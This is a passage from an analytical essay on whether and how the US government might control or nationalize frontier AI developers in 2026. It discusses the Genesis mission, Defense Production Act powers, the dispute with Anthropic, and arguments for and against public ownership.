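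Private companies supply most of the computing. A month before the order, NVIDIA and Oracle joined a plan to build a machine with 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips at Argonne, the successor to the wartime laboratory in Chicago. In June 2026, NNSA launched a cloud with Amazon Web Services that will hold its first Genesis work and link its laboratories and plants (NNSA 2026). It is the first cloud authorized to process Secret Restricted Data, which includes nuclear weapons secrets, across the whole nuclear weapons enterprise.

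There is much less evidence of results than of awards. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, said in October that the 12 teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but demonstrations by teams applying for money are weak evidence of a general speed-up. It is also unclear what would count as doubling productivity, since scientists who write with AI can easily publish twice as many papers without learning twice as much. Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis. If the reports are right, part of the $5 billion comes from other research, and any gains have to be weighed against the loss to that research.

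### What each side gives

| What changes hands | Who gives it | Example | Why the other side needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret knowledge | NNSA and its laboratories | The list of nuclear warning signs | A developer cannot lawfully collect it alone |
| Data | Laboratories | Decades of experiments | Much of it was never on the internet |
| Computing | Laboratories | Venado | It is already on a classified network |
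| Legal permission | Energy Department | Clearances and authorized networks | Nobody may handle Restricted Data without it |
| Models | Developers | o3 and Claude | A laboratory could not easily afford to train its own |
| Engineers | Developers | The team Anthropic offered | Few people know the models as well |

The developers get relatively little money from these partnerships. They gain tests they could not write themselves, demanding users, and some standing in Washington. Anthropic said publicly that it would use what it learned from the department's scientists to improve its tools, which it also sells to other customers.

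The laboratories get models that others paid to develop. The $5 billion for Genesis is an eighth of the $40 billion funding round that OpenAI announced in March 2025, and the government is spreading it over hundreds of projects. A program of that size can put frontier models to use but could hardly compete with the companies that make them.

### Suppliers to a state laboratory

Los Alamos still operates under its wartime arrangement, in which the government owns the laboratory and a contractor manages it. The contractor is now Triad National Security, whose three members include the University of California, the wartime contractor. OpenAI supplies a tool to the laboratory but does not help run it, hire its physicists or take responsibility for the warheads. DuPont, by contrast, was responsible for the plutonium at Hanford.

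IBM is a better match for AI developers. In 1944 Los Alamos installed IBM punched-card machines, which businesses used for accounting, to calculate how the plutonium bomb would implode. IBM went on selling its machines to banks and insurers, and nobody proposed turning it into a weapons laboratory. But unlike a punched-card machine, which did whatever sums its operator set up, an AI model comes with its developer's decisions about what to refuse. If the model is supplied by subscription, the developer can also change it or stop supplying it. A laboratory that depends on a model therefore has to deal with the developer's views on how it is used, which the Army never had to do with IBM.

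Companies' rights to the results have also changed. DuPont gave up its claim to patents, whereas Trump's order required the department to set rules for owning, licensing and selling what companies and laboratories discover together. A developer might therefore own valuable intellectual property from a Genesis project.

Commercial models would be harder to keep separate from nuclear secrets if the laboratories began training them on those secrets. OpenAI can sell the same o3 to a bank and to Los Alamos because the laboratory's questions do not alter the weights. If Los Alamos trained a copy further on the results of old nuclear tests, a skillful questioner might be able to extract those results from the model, and the government would probably have to treat all the new weights as Restricted Data. OpenAI could not then move the improved model to its own servers, even though it had built most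 of it.

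## Whether the government will take over frontier AI development

The government could take control of a model trained on nuclear secrets without buying the company that made it. In 1946 Congress went much further and made the government the owner of nuclear fuel and the plants that produced it. No president has a clear peacetime power to do the same to an AI developer, and by December 2026 none had tried. But officials had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its model and had discussed taking shares in the largest companies. An outright takeover looks unlikely in the next few years unless a war or a disaster changes what Congress is willing to vote for.

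### The monopoly of 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the AEC the owner of all fissionable material in the United States, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, including any produced later. Anyone who already held some had to give it up for compensation. The AEC also became the only lawful owner of plants that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time, although universities could keep small research machines. Companies could still mine uranium ore, but they needed a license to transfer the mined ore. The act barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and it canceled existing patents of that kind, with compensation.

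General Electric and Union Carbide could therefore earn fees for running the plants, but they could not own them, sell the product or build competing plants. Companies lost little from these restrictions in 1946, because nobody could yet sell electricity from a reactor. As commercial interest grew, Congress allowed private reactors in 1954 and private ownership of their fuel in 1964, but the government kept the enrichment plants until the 1990s.

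Congress could create this monopoly cheaply because the government already owned nearly everything it covered. The act mostly moved property from one public body to another and kept newcomers out. If the government took over AI development, it would be starting with property that private investors own.

### Powers over AI developers today

| Power | What it allows | Main limit | Use against an American AI developer by December 2026 |
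|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Putting federal orders first, making companies accept contracts, allocating goods and services | Doubtful for products a company does not make | Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Demanding information | Gives no say over development | Biden's reporting rule, later rescinded |
| Wartime seizure | Taking over a plant that refuses a military order | Needs war or imminent war, and fair payment | None |
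| Procurement exclusion | Keeping a supplier out of government systems | Does not reach private sales | Anthropic |
| Eminent domain | Taking private property for public use | Needs authority from Congress and just compensation | None |
| New legislation | Licensing, part ownership or full ownership | Needs votes in Congress and must respect the Constitution | None enacted |

People who talk about a takeover most often mention the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 Korean War law. It once let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, along with powers over prices, wages and labor disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles that remain. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and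 fill them first. Title III offers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII includes provisions for gathering information and lets companies make voluntary agreements to cooperate for national defense.

How far Title I reaches depends on what the government demands. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein examined the possibilities the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, considered three demands:

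- **Priority access.** The government moves to the front of the line for the same model everyone else buys. Agencies regularly use this power for defense purchases, including software.
- **The same model without contractual limits.** The government would argue that only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic would answer that its limits are part of the product, and that it sells Claude without them to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks the act's very broad wording on allocation arguably favors the government.
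- **A retrained model.** This looks much more like a new product, and the act does not clearly require a company to make one. Forced retraining could also violate the First Amendment if courts treat training choices as expression.

Judges may read the act narrowly. Rozenshtein points to the Supreme Court's recent decision against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which refused to read a vast power into ambiguous wording. Even if the government won on all three demands, Anthropic's shareholders would still own the company and its weights.

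The government apparently dropped this threat, as Lawfare reported, and chose to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. Prediction markets that week had put the chance of the designation at 16 percent and the chance that the government would use the act against Anthropic at 23 percent, according to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic and the Department of War*. The two measures were hard to combine, since the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while using the act implies that it is too important to do without. But Rozenshtein notes that a threat can work without a court victory if it frightens a company into agreeing.

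Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that using the act this way would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The act still had support from both parties in April, when a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew it for five years. The bill would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This is a modest restriction because a president can declare a national emergency by proclamation.

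The act is close to expiring. The American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026) confirms that the September funding law extended it, and the text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) sets the new expiration date at December 11, 2026. The act had already lapsed for several weeks in the fall of 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that a few provisions are exempt from the deadline, but these do not include Title I's power to compel companies.

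The government has used the Defense Production Act in 2026 largely to pay companies. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants. In June, Trump invoked the act to increase weapons production after the war with Iran had run down American stockpiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

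Presidents have stronger powers in a major war. If the country is at war or war is imminent, a separate defense law lets the president take over a plant that refuses an order for military supplies. No court has decided whether a data center counts as a plant under that law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block dealings with foreign countries and their citizens, but it does not authorize the seizure of an American company. A president who seizes a company without authority from a statute has a weak legal case, even during a war. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike while American troops were fighting in Korea, and the Supreme Court made him give them back.

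One court has upheld Anthropic's exclusion from government purchases, and another has rejected it. Excluding a supplier punishes the company without giving the government control over it. If anything, exclusion reduces the government's control, because the company no longer depends on the government as a customer.

The government could take ownership of a frontier AI developer through eminent domain, but doing so would be extraordinarily expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. A company at that price would cost about five times the federal government's annual research and development budget of roughly $200 billion. The Manhattan District cost roughly $40 billion in today's money. The government would still have to pay if it only copied the model weights, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the Constitution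 protects trade secrets as property. It also could not take the researchers, who would be free to resign.

### Three predictions from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to match and then surpass human researchers within a few years, and thought such systems would decide military competition between states. He argued that a startup could not protect them from Chinese spies, and that no government would leave the most powerful weapon in history to a private company. He therefore predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would gather the leading researchers in a secure facility for what he called "The Project". He thought this could happen without formal nationalization, because the developers might "voluntarily" merge their efforts and work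 with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

Events have supported some of Aschenbrenner's reasoning. Officials now treat leading models as a matter of national security, an intelligence chief coordinates federal AI policy, and companies make nominally voluntary commitments that are hard to refuse. But the developers still compete, choose their own research and sell to the public. The government responded to the cryptography findings by consulting the companies about disclosure. AI has advanced about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected, so slow progress cannot explain why the government project he predicted has not appeared. His deadline has not passed, but a government planning such a project by 2028 would probably have asked Congress for the money by now.

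A second prediction from that year, called soft nationalization, was that the government would gradually gain control over private AI developers through many separate powers, without taking ownership. Its proponents argued that the industry was too large, too expensive and too important to the economy for the state to absorb, and that officials could get most of what they wanted through contracts, security rules, export licenses, inspections and limits on customers. They expected officials to use another of these powers after each new scare, and to keep full ownership as a last resort.

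This prediction fits 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's. That year officials excluded one developer from defense work, stopped it from serving foreigners, arranged secret tests, and influenced which customers could use new models. But almost any regulation would count as evidence for the prediction, because its list of powers runs from reporting requirements to government control of a company's board. It also describes a steady increase in control, while the government has repeatedly backed down. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's reporting rule, abandoned a planned export rule on model weights, and soon lifted the license requirement on Anthropic's models. Control has grown since 2024, but unevenly, and much of it depends on the preferences of a few officials.

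The third prediction draws on the history of other technologies. The American military depends on electricity, steel, engines and computers, but the government buys all of these from private companies. It keeps military secrets by controlling the last steps of production, in which a contractor turns ordinary materials and parts into a bomber. On this view, nuclear weapons are an exception to the pattern, while AI models fit it because they are a general input like electricity. The Pentagon can therefore combine them with secret data and software without owning the companies that train them.

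The Pentagon's replacement of Claude supports this prediction, since it switched suppliers as a dissatisfied customer would. Government contracts also bring in only a small part of the developers' income. But the government can order a supplier to stop serving foreigners, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The comparison with electricity has also weakened because some models, such as Mythos Preview, are dangerous without any secret final step. If more of the danger lies in the general product, officials have more reason to control that product, whoever owns it.

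### What company leaders say

Executives have discussed nationalization more openly than most politicians. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said in June 2026 that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading developers, according to Fortune (2026). He had earlier linked the risk of nationalization to companies that threaten white-collar jobs and refuse to help the military, in remarks quoted by Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Although this warning also promoted Palantir, which makes its money from the kind of military work he was recommending, Karp was right that unpopular companies are easier to nationalize.

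Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". Asked whether the government would nationalize AI companies, he said it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reports. Neither remark commits OpenAI to anything. An executive who expects regulation may find it useful to sound relaxed about public ownership, especially if he thinks it is unlikely.

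### Government shares in AI companies

Buying or demanding shares in AI companies would be a smaller step for the government than taking them over. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies. Trump administration officials held preliminary talks about acquiring shares or sharing profits, according to press reports cited in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization while Trump was still considering public stakes, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026).

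Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend government stakes in major companies and argue that critics overlook their civic benefits. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders are more skeptical in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026). They think companies would give up shares because they expect to gain more from the favorable policies of a government protecting its investment. They would prefer separate public models and a tax on the energy AI companies use.

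If the government owned half of OpenAI, it would have a conflict of interest, because it would lose money whenever it delayed one of the company's models. Nonvoting shares would create this conflict without giving the government any say in what the company does. Voting shares would give it a say, but a president could then use a board seat to reward friends or punish critics, and the public might never hear about it.

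### The case for public ownership

Two months later, Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that the two companies may never be profitable because a new model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, the best models are much alike, and competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. If investors give up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders want Congress to turn them into public agencies. Research would continue in something like a national laboratory, and local or regional utilities would run the computing. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes, and researchers would earn civil-service pay.

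Supporters of public ownership expect a public developer to be more open, carry no advertising, and avoid repeating its rivals' expensive training runs. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. Waiting until a company fails also makes sense, because compensation depends on market value and the government would pay less. But neither company had failed by early December. And if free models are nearly as good, owning the two developers would give the government little control over AI, especially once lower pay had driven some of their researchers to other developers.

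The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to nationalize the AI companies without waiting for a crash. He made the case in a column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), which readers mistook for a call to bail the companies out. Three days later, he expanded on it in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), writing that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. He argues that a few rich men control something they themselves describe as a possible cause of human extinction, while the public cannot see inside their companies to learn whether the danger is real or a sales technique.

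The second half of that argument is strong because outsiders do need a way to check such claims, but inspectors with legal access could do that without government ownership. The legal plan does not work as it stands. The act has not included the power to requisition property since 1953, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. Ackerman also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but nationalization would place their models directly under the president, who commands that state.

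Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a private company with other customers and a right to sue. A federal AI agency would have had to follow the president's lawful orders, though its director could have argued or resigned. AEC chairman David Lilienthal argued over custody of the bomb, but he won only because Truman agreed with him.

### The case against government control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both full and partial government ownership. He argues that markets help people discover which ideas work, and that if the government part-owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He thinks government control of communications technology has a bad record on competition and free speech. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

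Competition helped the government when the Pentagon needed a replacement for Claude. The history of state-owned laboratories supports Thierer's argument less. Los Alamos and its sister laboratories invented a great deal under public ownership, although they had one customer and a very clear goal. Thierer also says little about the danger that competing companies will release models too early. Ordinary regulation might deal with that, as he suggests, but it would have to be much stricter than the voluntary arrangements of 2026.

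Critics of big technology companies have their own reasons to distrust a national project. Glickman, Kak and Myers West write that AI companies invoke an arms race and the Manhattan Project to make any restraint on them look unpatriotic. They add that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive. A project of the kind Aschenbrenner described could therefore leave the same executives in charge, with public money and fewer rivals.

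A single government project would also concentrate power, though its supporters can reasonably argue that it would reduce the pressure to race and leave fewer copies of the weights to steal. Competing developers can expose each other's mistakes, employees can leave one for another, and a customer refused by one can try the next. A single project would remove these checks when its product could do the work of much of a government's staff. A president who wanted to spy on opponents now needs many officials to cooperate, and some might refuse or talk to the press. With a sufficiently capable model that followed orders, the president would need far fewer officials.

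Gibbons is generally critical of nuclear analogies but finds them helpful here because they draw attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with that power. A state AI project would give the president control of a second technology that could harm millions of people.

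### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

The 1946 monopoly depended on a scarce material. Enriching uranium took enormous plants, and inspectors could measure the output and check whether any was missing from storage. AI models are harder to monopolize because someone can copy a model without removing the original. Chinese developers also publish strong models for anyone to download, so the American government would not have a monopoly even if it owned every domestic developer. It could control advanced chips more effectively, because these are physical, expensive and made in few places. The closest equivalent to the AEC's ownership of fissionable material would therefore be state control of chips and data centers, with the models still privately owned.

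A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would also take on the banks, hospitals and programmers that use the models every day. The bomb program had no such customers. The government would have to keep serving them, which weapons laboratories are not set up to do, or cut them off and damage the economy. Gibbons also points out that nuclear weapons cause harm directly, whereas harm from AI mostly occurs when someone misuses a model after its release. She cites two experts who see no nuclear counterpart to releasing a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. Restricting access to the weights would prevent some of that misuse, but it would also deny the tool to everyone else.

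War is a less decisive difference between the two cases than it seems. Congress gave the government its nuclear ownership monopoly a year after World War II ended. The United States was at war with Iran in 2026 and still did not take over an AI developer, perhaps because it could already buy what it wanted. A long war with China in which each side's AI models affected the outcome would be a much closer parallel to 1942.

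The most important difference is that private investors paid for AI, and they would expect compensation if the government took over and have the legal resources to demand it. This could change if the next generation of data centers became too expensive for investors, or if the companies asked for federal loan guarantees to build them. If the government covered the losses, it would have a strong claim to some of the control.

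### Control without ownership

These differences weaken the prediction of a takeover, but the relationship can become much closer without one. Classified work can make it hard for an agency to change suppliers. Officials can ask companies to keep discoveries secret, as they did with the cryptographic weaknesses. They can also penalize companies that refuse their demands, as they did twice with Anthropic in 2026.

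After 1954, the nuclear industry began moving into private ownership, but the government kept much of its control. Utilities owned their reactors, while the AEC decided who could build one, leased them the fuel and controlled much of what their engineers could know. Government contractors, by contrast, ran facilities they didn't own. The University of California employed the scientists at Los Alamos for more than sixty years without ever owning the laboratory.

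Private ownership still matters, mostly when the developer and the government disagree. A private developer can sue, keep its other customers and publish its side of the dispute. Its shareholders can also replace managers who give in too easily or too rarely. These protections weaken as the company comes to depend more on the government's goodwill, and it may stop using them long before it legally loses them.

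Gibbons wants to give the government space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. That does not require government ownership either. A law that set a waiting period before release, with published criteria and a right of appeal to a court, would give officials time and developers some protection from arbitrary decisions. To use the time well, the government would need enough technical staff, whom it has found hard to hire.

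### Events that would distinguish the predictions

| Event | Prediction it would support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Congress funds one secure facility and several developers move their main research there | Government project | Companies would give up separate research programs |
| Companies pool their weights and researchers under a voluntary agreement for national defense | Government project | The state could run the work without buying shares |
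| Congress requires a license for large training runs | Soft nationalization | Control would rest on law and come before a model exists |
| The NSA requires clearances for researchers on purely commercial projects | Soft nationalization | The state could decide who works on a private product |
| Government takes voting shares or board seats | Soft nationalization, moving toward ownership | Officials would take part in ordinary company decisions |
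| Agencies buy competing models and leave releases to the companies | State as customer | The government's power would come mainly from its purchases |
| A published model matches the best closed ones | State as customer | Controlling a few developers would no longer control the technology |

Early evidence will come from Congress and the Super Intelligence Force. If Congress renews the Defense Production Act after December 11 and limits Title I to declared emergencies, a future secretary will find it slightly harder to repeat Hegseth's threat. If it adds AI models to the products the government can compel companies to make, the threat will become much stronger. The Super Intelligence Force is due to finish its work by February 12, 2027. A licensing proposal would point toward soft nationalization, while another set of voluntary promises would barely change the predictions.

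A dispute over one dangerous model would be more informative than either date. It would need a developer that wanted to release the model, officials who wanted to stop it, and a way for the developer to verify its users' citizenship, so that an export order could not cut off Americans too. If the company released the model and kept its government contracts, the government would look like a customer that could object to a release but not prevent it. If officials stopped the release through a court or a new statute, they would have gained a power over private AI that they lacked in 2026. If they sent people to take charge of the servers, Aschenbrenner would have been right about the outcome, though perhaps not about how willingly the companies would accept it.
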